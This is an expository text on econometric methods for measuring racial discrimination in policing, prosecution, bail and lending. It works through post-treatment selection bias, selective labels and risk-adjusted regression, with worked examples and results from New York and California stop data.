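In the town, the recorded gap is −7 points, ρ is one half, and the rate for White civilians is 40%. The effect is −7 + 0.5 × 40 = 13 points. If the 100 Black civilians had been White, officers would have stopped only the 50 in serious cases and used force on 20 people instead of 33.

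The approach rests on four assumptions:

- Officers use force only on people they stop, and every such stop appears in the records.
- Officers never stop a White civilian whom they would have ignored if that person had been Black.
- Officers are at least as likely to use force in stops they would make regardless of race as in stops they make because of race.
- Once the analyst controls for the recorded facts, officers meet Black and White civilians in similar circumstances.

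The last of these is ignorability, the usual assumption that no relevant variable is missing. Knox and colleagues argue that a serious problem would remain even if this assumption were true, but they do not claim that it is. They also acknowledge that officers may sometimes stop White civilians because of race, for example on suspicion of having come to a Black neighborhood to buy drugs. Excluding all drug stops changed their results little.

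An analyst may also want the average effect over all stops, including stops of White civilians. This requires knowing how officers would have treated those White civilians if they had been Black, and an analyst can only estimate a range for this from the records. In the town, officers used force in 33 of the 100 stops of Black civilians, but an analyst who cannot tell serious stops from minor ones does not know how many of those 33 were serious. If force was equally common in serious and minor stops, the rate in serious stops would be 33%. If all 33 were serious, it would be 66%. Officers used force in 40% of serious stops of White civilians, so being Black would have changed that rate by between −7 and +26 percentage points.

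Averaging this with the 13 points for Black civilians gives an overall effect between 6.3 and 17.3 points. That range includes the true effect in the example, 12 points, but not the recorded gap of −7.

### What the correction does to the New York figures

Knox and colleagues applied their method to roughly 5 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2003 and 2013. The economist Roland Fryer had already used these records to compare how much force officers used on different groups, controlling for the civilian's age, sex and behavior, the precinct, the time of day and other factors. Knox and colleagues kept his main set of controls and added their correction for discriminatory stops.

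The values of ρ, the share of stops of Black civilians that were discriminatory, come from two earlier studies. Andrew Gelman, Jeffrey Fagan and Alex Kiss compared stops with the previous year's arrests, by precinct and type of crime. Their estimates imply that about 32% of stops of Black civilians cannot be explained by the arrest figures. Sharad Goel, Justin Rao and Ravi Shroff measured how often stops produced evidence of the suspected crime, and found a rate of 3.8% for White civilians and 2.5% for similar Black civilians. If officers would have found evidence on 3.8% of the Black civilians they would have stopped regardless of race, those stops make up at most 2.5 / 3.8, or 66%, of the total, and at least 34% were discriminatory.

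The table gives the estimated number of extra uses of force per 1,000 stops, compared with the same encounters involving White civilians. Each row also includes all more severe kinds of force.

| Minimum level of force | Black: uncorrected | Black: corrected range | Hispanic: uncorrected | Hispanic: corrected range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of hands | 23.5 | 87.0 to 96.7 | 15.4 | 78.9 to 88.3 |
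| Push to wall | 6.7 | 26.5 to 30.2 | 2.4 | 22.2 to 25.8 |
| Handcuffs | 4.0 | 16.6 to 19.1 | 0.4 | 13.1 to 15.3 |
| Pointing a weapon | 0.6 | 1.6 to 1.9 | −0.3 | 0.8 to 1.0 |

These are the originally published figures. Knox and colleagues have since corrected the article twice, without changing its conclusions. An *Erratum* (2020) changed a sentence about Hispanic civilians pushed to a wall, which had quoted the wrong entry. The sentence should have given at least 22 extra cases per 1,000 stops, nine times the estimate that isn't corrected for bias, instead of 26 and eleven times. A *Corrigendum* (2026) reported that a coding error had set ρ to 0.35 for Black civilians, when the article said 0.32. With 0.32, the lower limit for handcuffs is 15.5 instead of 16.6.

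New York police used force on Black and Hispanic civilians 779,894 times in this period. The uncorrected comparison implies that about 10% of these cases (about 75,000) would not have happened if the civilians had been White. The corrected estimate is 39% (about 307,000).

Nearly all of this increase depends on ρ. The uncorrected 10% means that White civilians in the same stops would have faced 90% as much force. If officers would have made only two-thirds of those stops had the civilians been White (ρ = 1/3), White civilians would have faced 60% as much force, so 40% of the force was discriminatory. If ρ were 1/6, the discriminatory share would be 25%.

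Two different methods gave similar values of ρ, which is reassuring, but both used the New York stop records, and neither could observe the people whom officers ignored. Gelman, Fagan and Kiss used arrests as a proxy for crime. Knox and colleagues think this makes the estimate of ρ too low, because the arrests may themselves reflect discrimination. The calculation from evidence found in stops assumes that the Black and White civilians whom officers would have stopped anyway were equally likely to have evidence on them. The claim that the uncorrected figures are too low seems much safer than the exact figure of 39%.

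Knox and colleagues also found that Fryer had removed some outcomes from the data himself. When he studied a severe kind of force, he dropped all stops in which officers had used only milder force, instead of counting them as stops without severe force. In his analysis of batons and pepper spray, this removed 21.5% of all stops and 99.8% of all uses of force.

### Studying only the later decision

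Gaebler and colleagues reply that an analyst can validly study a later decision even if discrimination affected which people reached that stage. In their study of prosecutors, they measure the effect of race only from the moment a prosecutor reads the police report. The prosecutor's perception of race cannot have caused the arrest, even if the officer's perception did. An analyst can therefore treat the arrest and the contents of the report as already fixed, like the suspect's age.

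Their estimand, which they call the second-stage sample average treatment effect, is the average effect of changing "White" to "Black" in the report, among only the people whom police arrested. Researchers can estimate it from the records under two conditions. The first, subset ignorability, is that among arrested people with the same recorded facts, the decisions the prosecutor would make under each label are unrelated to the suspect's actual label. The second, overlap, is that every combination of recorded facts occurs among both Black and White arrestees.

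When both conditions hold, the analyst can use the ordinary comparison with controls: sort the cases into sets with matching facts, compare charging rates within each set, and average the differences, giving larger sets more weight. Subset ignorability fails if, for example, the prosecutor reads witness statements that the analyst does not have and that are more common in White suspects' cases. Gaebler and colleagues therefore regard the danger as omitted-variable bias, not post-treatment bias.

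They tested this in a simulation in which police saw 30% of White people and 20% of Black people taking part in a drug deal. The simulated officers were biased in whom they arrested and in what they reported. The prosecutor never saw the suspect's behavior and relied on the police report and the suspect's race and criminal history. They simulated 10,000 datasets for each of 25 combinations of officer and prosecutor bias.

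With all three facts as inputs, the estimates of the prosecutor's bias were correct on average, however biased the officers were. Without the police report, the estimates were too low. The reports less often described arrested Black people as dealing drugs, so the prosecutor had less reason to charge them, but an analyst without the reports would not know this. The 95% confidence intervals for these estimates contained the true value only 1% to 30% of the time, instead of 95%.

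Gaebler and colleagues studied felony arrests in a large US county from 2013 to 2019. Prosecutors charged 51% of the 14,686 Black suspects and 50% of the 11,232 White suspects. After controls for the alleged offense, criminal history, location and other facts, the rate for Black suspects was 0.8 percentage points lower than for White suspects, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a separate comparison of 34,871 men and women, the rate for men was 2.5 percentage points higher than for similar women.

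The data lacked some information that prosecutors see, such as forensic evidence, so the result is only moderately secure. Gaebler and colleagues cite mixed findings from other research. One study found disparate treatment by federal prosecutors in charges carrying mandatory minimum sentences, while several studies of other prosecutors found little or none.

The whole process can be unfair even if prosecutors treat suspects equally. In the 1,637 cases of alleged drug possession in the county's data, prosecutors charged Black and White suspects at nearly identical rates. But 62% of the people they charged were Black, far above the Black share of the county's population. Gaebler and colleagues note that this could be a disparate impact if prosecuting drug possession does not serve the community's goals.

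### The dispute over subset ignorability

Knox and colleagues responded in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (2020) that subset ignorability is a "knife-edge" assumption. Suppose officers stop Black civilians for jaywalking or assault, but White civilians only for assault. The recorded stops of the two groups are then comparable only if officers are equally violent toward jaywalkers and people suspected of assault. Even randomly assigning civilians to encounters could not guarantee this, because officers would still choose whom to stop. Knox and colleagues prove that if Black and White civilians also differ before the encounter in ways the analyst cannot see, the assumption can hold only if two biases cancel exactly.

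The objection is strong for studies of police use of force. The same officer decides whether to stop someone and whether to use force, and the officer's suspicion or mood can affect both decisions without appearing in any record. The objection is much weaker for studies of prosecutors who work from a file. If the file records whether the suspect was jaywalking or committing assault, an analyst with the same file can compare similar cases. In the simulation, the estimates were correct because the analyst had all the information that influenced the prosecutor, so their accuracy did not depend on errors happening to cancel out.

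The response was to an early draft, in which Gaebler and colleagues said that their formal results held for either one or two decision makers. In their later version, they concede that a single officer's use of force is hard to study this way, because it is difficult to imagine changing the officer's perception of a civilian's race partway through an encounter.

Much of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Knox and colleagues would ask how much less force Black civilians in the hypothetical town would have faced if they had been White from the start, which is 13 fewer cases per 100 stops. Gaebler and colleagues would ask how much race matters once an officer has stopped someone. In serious cases, it makes a difference of 10 points. In minor cases, officers never stopped White civilians, so there is no overlap and the difference can't be estimated from the records.

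A city that wants to reduce discriminatory violence needs the first number, because fewer unjustified stops would also mean less force. A chief prosecutor who wants to know whether staff treat suspects equally needs the equivalent of the second. Knox and colleagues hold the location of each encounter fixed, so their estimate excludes any discrimination in where a department sends its officers. Gaebler and colleagues point out that the analyst always has to choose a starting point. It could be the arrest, the stop, the officer's first sight of the civilian, or the decision to patrol that neighborhood.

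### Selection can also exaggerate discrimination

The records do not always understate discrimination. Suppose half of a second town's officers are calm and half are rough. Calm officers stop 40% of the people they see, regardless of race, and use force in 10% of stops. Rough officers stop 10% of White civilians and 40% of Black civilians, and use force in 50% of stops, also regardless of race.

| Officers | White: encounters | White: stops | White: force | Black: encounters | Black: stops | Black: force |
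|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 100 | 40 | 4 | 100 | 40 | 4 |
| Rough | 100 | 10 | 5 | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| All | 200 | 50 | 9 (18%) | 200 | 80 | 24 (30%) |

The recorded gap in the use of force is 12 points. But once an officer has stopped someone, race makes no difference to whether the officer uses force, so the correct estimate of discrimination after the stop is zero. The records exaggerate it because stops of Black civilians more often involve a rough officer.

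Discrimination is larger than the records suggest when it is measured from the moment police first see the civilian. If the 80 Black civilians had been White, police would have used force against them 9 times instead of 24, a difference of almost 19 percentage points. Averaged over all 130 stops, however, the effect is 11.5 points, slightly less than the recorded gap.

Knox and colleagues concluded that the bias in the average over all stops is always downward. Their proof assumes that stops made because of race are no more violent than other stops, so it doesn't cover this town, where officers used force in half of the stops they made because of race but in only 18% of the stops of Black civilians they would have made anyway. The assumption is plausible if stops made because of race are mostly for trivial conduct, but less plausible if the most violent officers are also the most biased in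 choosing whom to stop.

### Finding out whom the police ignored

These calculations would be much easier with a count of all encounters by race. In the first town, officers stopped all the Black civilians they saw and half the White civilians. Multiplying each group's rate of force by its rate of stops, then subtracting, gives 33% × 1 − 40% × 0.5 = 13 percentage points. This requires no assumption about which stops were discriminatory.

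Knox and colleagues propose using traffic cameras to get such counts. A researcher could take a random sample of passing cars, use their license plates to find out which ones the police stopped, and check whether a search or force followed. The cameras would also record most of what an officer could see before a stop, such as the car's speed and condition. The method would not suit rare events such as shootings, because the sample might contain very few or none.

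Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, need even less information, because they estimate a ratio of risks instead of a difference:

risk ratio = (Black rate of force / White rate of force) × (Black-to-White ratio in stops / Black-to-White ratio in encounters)

The rates of force come from the stop records, and the researcher needs to know only the racial mix of encounters, not their number. In the first town, the ratio of the recorded rates is 33 / 40, or 0.825. There are two Black civilians for every White civilian in the stops, compared with one in the encounters, so the risk ratio is 0.825 × 2 = 1.65. This matches the true ratio, because officers used force on 33 of the 100 Black civilians they encountered and 20 of the 100 White civilians. The method still requires ignorability, but it makes no assumption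 about which kinds of stops are more violent, or about whether officers ever stop White civilians because of race.

Zhao and colleagues applied the formula to the New York records. The stops alone gave a risk ratio of 1.29. When they used surveys of the general population and of people's contact with the police to estimate the racial mix of encounters, the ratio rose to between 13.6 and 32.3, depending on the survey.

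These figures are far less certain than their narrow confidence intervals suggest. The estimate of 13.6 assumes that the metropolitan area's population has the same racial mix as the people police see. If police see Black residents three times as often as White residents, perhaps because more officers patrol their neighborhoods, the ratio falls to about 4.5. The calculation also did not control for location or behavior. Zhao and colleagues repeated it for each precinct using census data, but a precinct's residents can differ greatly from the people who pass through it. The Central Park precinct, for example, has only 25 recorded residents.

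### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Records of bail hearings include every defendant but not every outcome. If a judge detains someone before trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have missed a court date or committed a crime. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it also affected the Chilean bail study. Label bias is a different problem, in which the outcome is recorded incorrectly.

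Looking only at released defendants can bias a test because judges try to release the safest people, partly based on information that is not in the file. The economists David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull found a way to address this problem in New York City, where defendants in the same court and period are assigned to judges almost at random. Different judges therefore see similar defendants, but some release many more of them than others.

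Suppose three judges handle similar defendants from the same group.

| Judge | Share released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 20% |
| Average | 80% | 23% |
| Lenient | 90% | 26% |
| Imaginary judge who releases everyone | 100% | 29% (extrapolated) |

The misconduct rate rises by 3 points for each additional 10% of defendants released. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone gives a rate of 29%, which estimates the group's average risk, including the people whom real judges detained. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull make this calculation separately for Black and White defendants.

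*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* defines discrimination as the gap in release rates between Black and White defendants who would behave the same way if released. No one can tell how a particular detained person would have behaved, but knowing each group's average risk is enough to correct the comparison. The paper attributes about two-thirds of the gap between Black and White release rates in New York to discrimination in this sense. This definition includes the unequal effects of rules that look neutral, so it is closer to disparate impact than to disparate treatment.

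### Measuring discrimination by an algorithm

The same approach can test an algorithm that recommends which defendants to release. The algorithm can produce a recommendation for every defendant, including those whom judges detained, but the records don't show how the detained defendants would have behaved if released.

| Behavior if released | A: defendants | A: algorithm recommends release | B: defendants | B: algorithm recommends release |
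|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct | 300 | 180 (60%) | 400 | 200 (50%) |
| No misconduct | 700 | 630 (90%) | 600 | 480 (80%) |
| All | 1,000 | 810 (81%) | 1,000 | 680 (68%) |

The raw gap is 13 points. Among people who would behave alike, the gap is 10 points. The other 3 points arise because a larger share of group B would commit misconduct.

An analyst can see only the bottom row but can reconstruct the rest from two estimates for each group: the share of defendants who would commit misconduct, and the share who would commit misconduct and whom the algorithm would release. The analyst calculates both shares among the defendants each judge released, then extrapolates to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. For group A, the estimates are 30% and 18%. The algorithm recommends releasing 81% of the group, so 63% of the group (81% minus 18%) must be people it would release who would behave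 well. Since 70% of the group would behave well, the algorithm would release 90% of them (63/70).

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull applied this method in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* to a machine-learning model for New York bail decisions. The model did not use race or ethnicity, but it recommended releasing White defendants 8 percentage points more often than Black defendants who would behave the same way. This difference accounted for 77% of the raw gap in its recommendations, which implies that the raw gap was about 10 points. A simpler model, inspired by a widely used risk assessment tool, discriminated to a similar degree.

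The method depends on three assumptions. Judges must be assigned nearly at random, which researchers can partly check by comparing the defendants each judge receives. A judge must affect misconduct only through the release decision, so the estimates could be wrong if strict judges also impose conditions that change how released defendants behave. The relationship between release rates and misconduct must also stay the same beyond the release rate of the most lenient real judge.

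The last assumption matters less if some judges release nearly everyone. In the example with three judges, the lenient judge released 90 of every 100 defendants, and 26% of those released committed misconduct, which is 23.4 per 100 defendants. Whatever the other 10 would have done, the group's risk must be between 23.4% and 33.4%. If the most lenient judge had released only 70 of every 100, and 20% of those had committed misconduct, the range would be 14% to 44%. A straight line would still give a single estimate, but that estimate would depend much more on guesswork.

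The method also treats recorded misconduct as actual misconduct, so label bias remains a problem if police are quicker to arrest Black people. It compares people by what they would do rather than by how risky they looked at the time, a choice some researchers dispute.

### Removing the discrimination

In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull explain that an algorithm discriminates if its inputs differ systematically between Black and White people who would behave the same way.

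Suppose a risk score adds 5 points for each previous arrest. Among people who would behave the same way if released, group B averages one more previous arrest than group A because police patrol its neighborhoods more heavily. Group B's scores are then 5 points higher on average for the same behavior. Subtracting one arrest from each group B member's count removes this gap.

The size of the adjustment is hard to estimate because nobody knows how detained people would have behaved if released. The economists estimated it by comparing judges, as before. They found that their corrected algorithms eliminated discrimination in the New York data and predicted misconduct more accurately, because the correction also accounted for the missing outcomes.

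In the simple example, the correction works only on average. If the number of arrests varies more in one group than in the other, equal average scores can still lead to unequal release rates at a given cutoff. The correction also gives two people with the same record different scores because of their group, as some corrections for mismeasured outcomes do, and this could count as disparate treatment.

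### A model tested only on approved applicants

A lender that tests a new model on its old loans knows who repaid only among the people it approved, so its past decisions may make the new model look fair even if it isn't.

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for loans, and 800 in each group would repay. A new model approves applicants who have savings and refuses those who do not. In the past, loan officers approved everyone from group A. They approved everyone from group B who had savings, but only a quarter of those who did not.

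| Applicants who would repay | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| With savings | 640 | 400 |
| Without savings, so the model refuses them | 160 | 400 |
| **Share the model refuses** | **20%** | **50%** |
| Approved in the past, with savings | 640 | 400 |
| Approved in the past, without savings | 160 | 100 |
| **Share the model refuses, in old loans** | **20%** | **20%** |

Among the old loans, the model would refuse 20% of good borrowers from each group, and the lender might report that the model treats the groups equally. Among all applicants, it would refuse 20% of good borrowers from group A and 50% from group B. The test misses 300 good borrowers from group B because the loan officers had already refused them. Adding more old loans would not help, because the same officers would have chosen those borrowers too.

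If the officers chose at random which of group B's applicants without savings to approve, an analyst could count each one they approved as four people and recover the correct 50%. But loan officers seldom choose at random. They may have picked applicants who interviewed well, and those applicants would probably repay more often than the ones they refused. This weighting could then make the refused applicants look safer than they were. It would be impossible if the officers had approved nobody from group B without savings.

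If the lender assigned applications to its officers at random, and some officers approved many more than others, an analyst could use the method that Arnold, Dobbie and Hull developed for judges. A lender that has always applied one automatic cutoff has no such differences between officers. To find out who repays, it could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and accept some extra defaults. Without such a sample, it can still calculate the best and worst results consistent with its records, by assuming first that all the refused applicants would have repaid and then that none would. The range will be wide for any group that the lender often refused.

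## Risk-adjusted regression, which controls only for estimated risk

Records of decisions alone can't show which controls are legitimate, because that depends on who would have repaid, reoffended or carried a weapon. Jung and colleagues therefore also use records of outcomes. They control for a single number, each person's estimated risk, instead of a long list of variables, and compare how often people from different groups receive a decision when their estimated risk is the same. They call this risk-adjusted regression and use it to test for disparate impact.

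### How the method works

Suppose a lender considers both payment history and postcode. It approves 90% of applicants who have good histories and live in the north of the city. A bad history lowers the chance of approval by 40 percentage points and an address in the south lowers it by 20, whatever the applicant's group. In past loans, 5% of borrowers with good histories defaulted, compared with 20% of those with bad ones, and postcode made no difference to the default rate. In group A, 80% of applicants have good histories and 75% live in the north. In group B, the figures are 40% and 25%. Within each group, history and postcode are unrelated.

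The first step is to predict default from everything in the file. Since postcode does not help, the model gives every applicant a risk of either 5% or 20%. The second step is to compare approval rates at each level of risk.

| Estimated risk | A: applicants | A: approved | B: applicants | B: approved | Gap (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 680 (85%) | 400 | 300 (75%) | −10 points |
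| 20% | 200 | 90 (45%) | 600 | 210 (35%) | −10 points |
| All | 1,000 | 770 (77%) | 1,000 | 510 (51%) | −26 points |

The raw gap is 26 points. A kitchen-sink regression would estimate a gap of zero, because applicants with the same payment history and postcode do equally well in both groups. Among applicants of equal risk, the gap is 10 points, all due to the postcode rule. The other 16 points come from differences in payment history, which does predict default.

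Real files produce thousands of different risk estimates, so the second step needs a regression. If μ is a person's risk, given everything on record about them including their group, the 2019 version of the method fits

log odds of the decision = θ(group) + g(μ)

Here g is a curve that describes how decisions change with risk. Jung and colleagues suggest a straight line on the log-odds scale if decisions change gradually, and a separate level for each band of risk if the decision maker seems to apply a cutoff. They set θ to zero for the comparison group, usually the majority, so that θ for any other group is its difference in log odds at equal risk. The estimand behind this coefficient is

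average over risk of [log odds(decision | group B, μ) − log odds(decision | group A, μ)]

where each level of risk counts in proportion to the number of people who have it. In the example, 1,200 of the 2,000 applicants have a 5% risk and 800 have a 20% risk. The average works out to an odds ratio of about 0.58, meaning that group B's odds of approval are 0.58 times those of group A at equal risk. A later version of the work, *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues), uses a linear regression instead, which would give the answer directly as −10 percentage points.

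The third step is a sensitivity analysis, which measures how much errors in the risk estimates could change the result. Researchers can run it with rar, a software package released with *Mitigating Omitted- and Included-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2024).

Risk-adjusted regression compares people with the same risk, meaning the risk a well-informed observer could have predicted at the time. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, in studying bail, instead compare defendants who would actually have behaved the same way. Grossman, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*, object to that choice with the example of a judge who can tell exactly which defendants have a 10% chance of misconduct and which have a 40% chance. The judge releases all the low-risk defendants and detains all the high-risk ones.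 If 30% of one group and 40% of another are high-risk, the judge releases 78% of the first group's members who would have behaved well, but only 69% of the second's. This would count as discrimination under Arnold, Dobbie and Hull's measure, but not under risk-adjusted regression.

The objection is persuasive if the question is whether the judge did anything wrong, since nobody could have picked out the well-behaved people among the high-risk defendants. But the second group's well-behaved members still go to jail more often, and a reformer might look for better information about them.

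### Each variable counts as far as it predicts risk

Ayres proposed capping the coefficient on a doubtful control, and critics asked who would choose the cap. Jung and colleagues describe their method as a formal version of this idea, in which the outcome data determine how much weight each variable gets. In the example, postcode does not help predict default, so it does not justify any disparity.

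Suppose instead that applicants from the south default 1 percentage point more often than applicants from the north with the same history. A bad history raises risk by 15 points and the lender cuts approvals by 40 points for it, so each point of risk lowers approvals by a little under 3 points. Living in the south would then justify a reduction of about 3 points, far less than the 20 that the lender imposes. The risk-adjusted gap would shrink only from 10 points to about 8. If income were also in the file and overlapped with postcode, the risk model would divide their shared predictive power between them, and nobody would have to defend a separate cap for each.

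*Griggs* shows why this flexibility helps. The Supreme Court treated the high school diploma as irrelevant to the jobs at Duke Power, in which case an analyst can leave it out of the controls. But Jung and colleagues note that a diploma probably predicts performance slightly, even among employees with the same experience. A risk model can give the diploma a small weight, whereas an analyst who must either include it or drop it will give it too much weight or none.

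The method uses the lender's own behavior to estimate how approvals change with risk. It therefore tests whether the lender responds to the same risk in the same way across groups, but does not test whether the lender is too cautious with everybody.

### Why the risk model includes the protected attribute

Jung and colleagues include race or sex when estimating risk, even in a test for discrimination by that attribute, because a model without it can get the risk wrong for a whole group. Women, for example, reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a model that omits sex can overestimate women's risk.

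Suppose men with two previous arrests and women with four both have a 20% chance of reoffending, and a judge detains both groups equally often. A model that ignores sex would rate the women as riskier because they have more arrests. The judge would then appear to favor women by detaining them less often than men with the same estimated risk.

The problem arises in lending too. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited about 80,000 personal loans from an online platform and found that a model without race or gender overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers. An analyst who controlled for that model's scores would compare people whose real risks differed.

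However, the decision maker may not be allowed to use the attribute. If a lender's model ignores gender and so overestimates women's risk, a risk-adjusted regression that includes gender will correctly show that women get worse decisions than men who are equally likely to repay. But fair-lending law prohibits the most direct remedy, adding gender to the lender's model.

Grossman and colleagues raise a different concern, that including the attribute in the risk model can hide disparate treatment. An officer who searches men more often than women who behave the same way, on the grounds that men more often carry weapons, is treating people differently because of their sex. If the risk model includes sex, the difference will appear justified. A decision maker can therefore pass a risk-adjusted test for disparate impact and still engage in disparate treatment. In the New York study, the choice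 hardly mattered because the risk estimates were essentially the same with or without race.

### Frisks by the New York police

Jung and colleagues tried the method on 2.2 million pedestrian stops by the New York Police Department between 2008 and 2011. An officer who believes a stopped pedestrian has a weapon may frisk them by patting down their outer clothing. The decision to frisk suits the method unusually well because a frisk has one legal purpose, the officer's safety, and the police recorded whether each frisk found a weapon.

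For every stop, officers filled in a standard form with the time and place, the person's age, sex and race, the suspected crime, and the reasons for the stop, such as a "suspicious bulge" or "furtive movements". The researchers used frisks from 2008 and 2009 to train a model to predict whether a frisk would find a weapon. They then used the model to estimate the risk for everyone officers stopped in 2010 and 2011, including people who were not frisked. Because the years were separate, the model could not have memorized the outcomes of the stops it scored.

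Officers frisked 44% of the White people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The table gives the odds of a frisk for Black and Hispanic people, relative to White people, under each choice of controls.

| Controls | Black people: odds ratio | Hispanic people: odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
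| Estimated risk only | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

An odds ratio of 2 is a large difference. If officers frisked 44% of White people at some level of risk, they would frisk about 61% of Black people at the same level.

The risk-adjusted ratios are higher than the raw ones because the White people whom officers stopped were more likely to be armed. By the model's estimates, 2.7% of them had a weapon, compared with 1.5% of Black people and 1.7% of Hispanic people. On risk alone, officers should have frisked White people more often, and they frisked them less. (The difference in risk also suggests that officers stopped Black and Hispanic people on weaker evidence. Jung and colleagues treat this as only weak evidence of bias, since officers stop people for many reasons besides weapons.)

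The kitchen-sink regression gives a much lower figure because it controls for facts like furtive movements, which officers recorded more often for some racial groups than others but which are weak predictors of whether someone has a weapon. The researchers had already left out hair and eye color, which are obvious proxies for race and made the understatement worse when included.

The kitchen-sink result is still useful because it suggests disparate treatment. A ratio of 1.2 among people with the same recorded behavior is hard to explain by any neutral rule based on the information on the form. After hearing similar evidence in *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), a federal court ruled that the department's stops violated the equal protection clause. The risk-adjusted ratio of 2 includes both that treatment and the effect of neutral rules that had little to do with weapons.

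### Checking the New York result

The department might have had a reason to frisk more readily in some places. Frisking low-risk people in high-crime neighborhoods might deter others from carrying weapons, and each frisk takes less time when more officers are nearby. Jung and colleagues call the merits of such policies debatable, but they added controls for the precinct and for whether the stop was in public housing or on public transit, to test whether location could explain the gap. The ratio for Hispanic people fell from 1.9 to 1.6, and the ratio for Black people hardly changed.

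The later version instead sorts the city's 76 precincts into three sets by the racial mix of the people stopped there. The disparities were similar in all three sets, but less robust to errors in the risk estimates in precincts where nearly everyone stopped was Black or Hispanic.

These checks understate the disparate impact if the department frisks people more readily in Black neighborhoods without good reason. Comparing people within a precinct then removes part of that impact from the estimate, just as controlling for a lender's postcode rule does. The 1.6 for Hispanic people is therefore the right figure only if the differences between precincts were justified.

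Nobody knows the true disparity in New York, so the researchers also tested the method on simulated data, where they did know it. They used real stops to estimate how the chances of a frisk and of a weapon depended on the recorded facts other than race, then simulated 10 million stops from these estimates. The simulated officers never considered race, but they responded to facts that were poor guides to risk. As a result, the true odds ratios for being frisked at equal risk were 1.6 for Black people and 1.7 for Hispanic people.

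The researchers then gave each method 100,000 of the simulated stops without the true risks. The kitchen-sink regression found almost no difference between the groups, which was correct for disparate treatment but badly wrong for disparate impact. The risk-adjusted regression came very close to the true ratios. In the later version, they repeated this with 100 simulated datasets and a linear regression that did not quite match how the data were generated. The estimates were sometimes slightly too high or too low, but still close.

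This shows that the calculation works when its assumptions are true. In the simulation, the analyst could see everything that influenced both the officer's decision and the chance of finding a weapon, but real officers see and hear much that they don't record on the form.

### Searches in California

A 2015 California law requires police to record details of every stop. Grossman and colleagues used these records to study about 1.5 million stops of drivers and pedestrians in 2022 by the 50 agencies that reported the most stops. To study only searches that officers chose to make, they excluded stops of people the officer knew to be on parole or wanted under a warrant, and did not count routine searches such as those after an arrest. Officers searched 20% of the Black people they stopped, 15% of the Hispanic people and 9% of the White people.

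For each agency, the researchers trained a separate model on past searches to predict whether a search would find contraband, such as drugs or weapons. At several large agencies, officers searched Black and Hispanic people considerably more often than White people with the same estimated risk. The researchers call this suggestive, and say it does not prove that any agency broke the law. The evidence is weaker than the New York result in one respect, because California officers searched far fewer people, and risk estimates for the rest had to be extrapolated. New York officers frisked about half of the people they stopped, including many with very low risk, so the model there was trained on a wide range of cases.

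Grossman and colleagues used the risk estimates in another way. Even if the defendant in a disparate impact case justifies its policy, the plaintiff can win by showing that another workable policy would serve the same goal with a smaller disparity. Risk-adjusted regression helps to decide whether a policy is justified, but it does not identify an alternative.

To find one, the researchers considered policies under which officers search everyone above a certain level of risk and nobody below it. In their example, a police agency searches 10% of White drivers and 25% of Black drivers, or 2.5 times as many. Searching everyone with a risk above 10% would find the same amount of contraband, but officers would search 15% of White drivers and 20% of Black drivers, or 1.33 times as many. In the California data, the researchers found such policies that would have recovered more contraband with fewer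 searches and smaller racial disparities.

An officer at the roadside may not be able to follow such a policy, since the decision to search is often made in a split second and the model may rely on patterns that no person would notice. The researchers suggest using simpler models for such decisions. A tax agency or a bank has less reason not to follow the policy, because it has time and computers.

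New York also had room for improvement. Officers there frisked more than 40% of even the lowest-risk people, while the highest-risk people had only about a 10% chance of being armed. Jung and colleagues argue that if officers concentrated on the people most likely to be armed, they would find as many weapons with far fewer frisks, particularly of Black and Hispanic people. Courts have not settled whether the law can require a decision maker to adopt a more efficient policy like this.

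### Decisions with more than one goal

Controlling for risk alone is enough only if the decision has one main purpose. Finding a weapon near a school may matter more than finding one elsewhere, so an officer could reasonably frisk lower-risk people there. Jung and colleagues suggest either replacing risk with a measure of overall value, which is difficult to construct, or adding a control for being near a school. But the second option can bring back included-variable bias. If an officer has good reason to lower the standard slightly near schools but lowers it drastically, the control will remove the effect of the whole reduction from the estimated disparity, including the unjustified part.

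The California study assumes that officers search only to find contraband. If some searches had another legitimate purpose, part of the disparity could be justified in a way that the risk model does not capture. Jung and colleagues would allow extra controls only with a clearly stated reason, and warn that adding every available factor would recreate the test that risk-adjusted regression was meant to replace.

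Risk-adjusted regression is harder to apply to college admissions. Grossman and Goel, with Sabina Tomkins and Lindsay Page, have studied the disparate impact of admissions policies on Asian American applicants. Colleges care about grades, athletics, the arts, donations and the makeup of the class, so they have no single outcome comparable to default for a lender. An analyst who predicts first-year grades and controls for the prediction assumes that colleges should select for first-year grades.

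### Outcomes that are wrong or missing

The method also assumes that the recorded outcome accurately measures the true one, so it can suffer from label bias, for example if the risk model predicts arrests instead of crimes. Whether a frisk finds a weapon is a much better measure than whether someone is arrested, because it depends less on anyone's judgment, though an officer may still miss a weapon or search some people more thoroughly.

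Many decisions leave no usable outcome. *using machine bias to measure human bias* (2024) explains that organizations usually can't check whether their mistakes fall more heavily on one group, because they lack a "gold standard" record of what the correct decisions would have been. It proposes a machine-learning method for measuring bias when such records are scarce.

Selective labels remain a problem even when outcomes are reliable. Jung and colleagues train their risk model on people who were frisked, so they have to assume ignorability to apply it to everyone else. Here, ignorability means that among people with the same recorded facts, those whom officers frisked were no more likely to have a weapon than the others.

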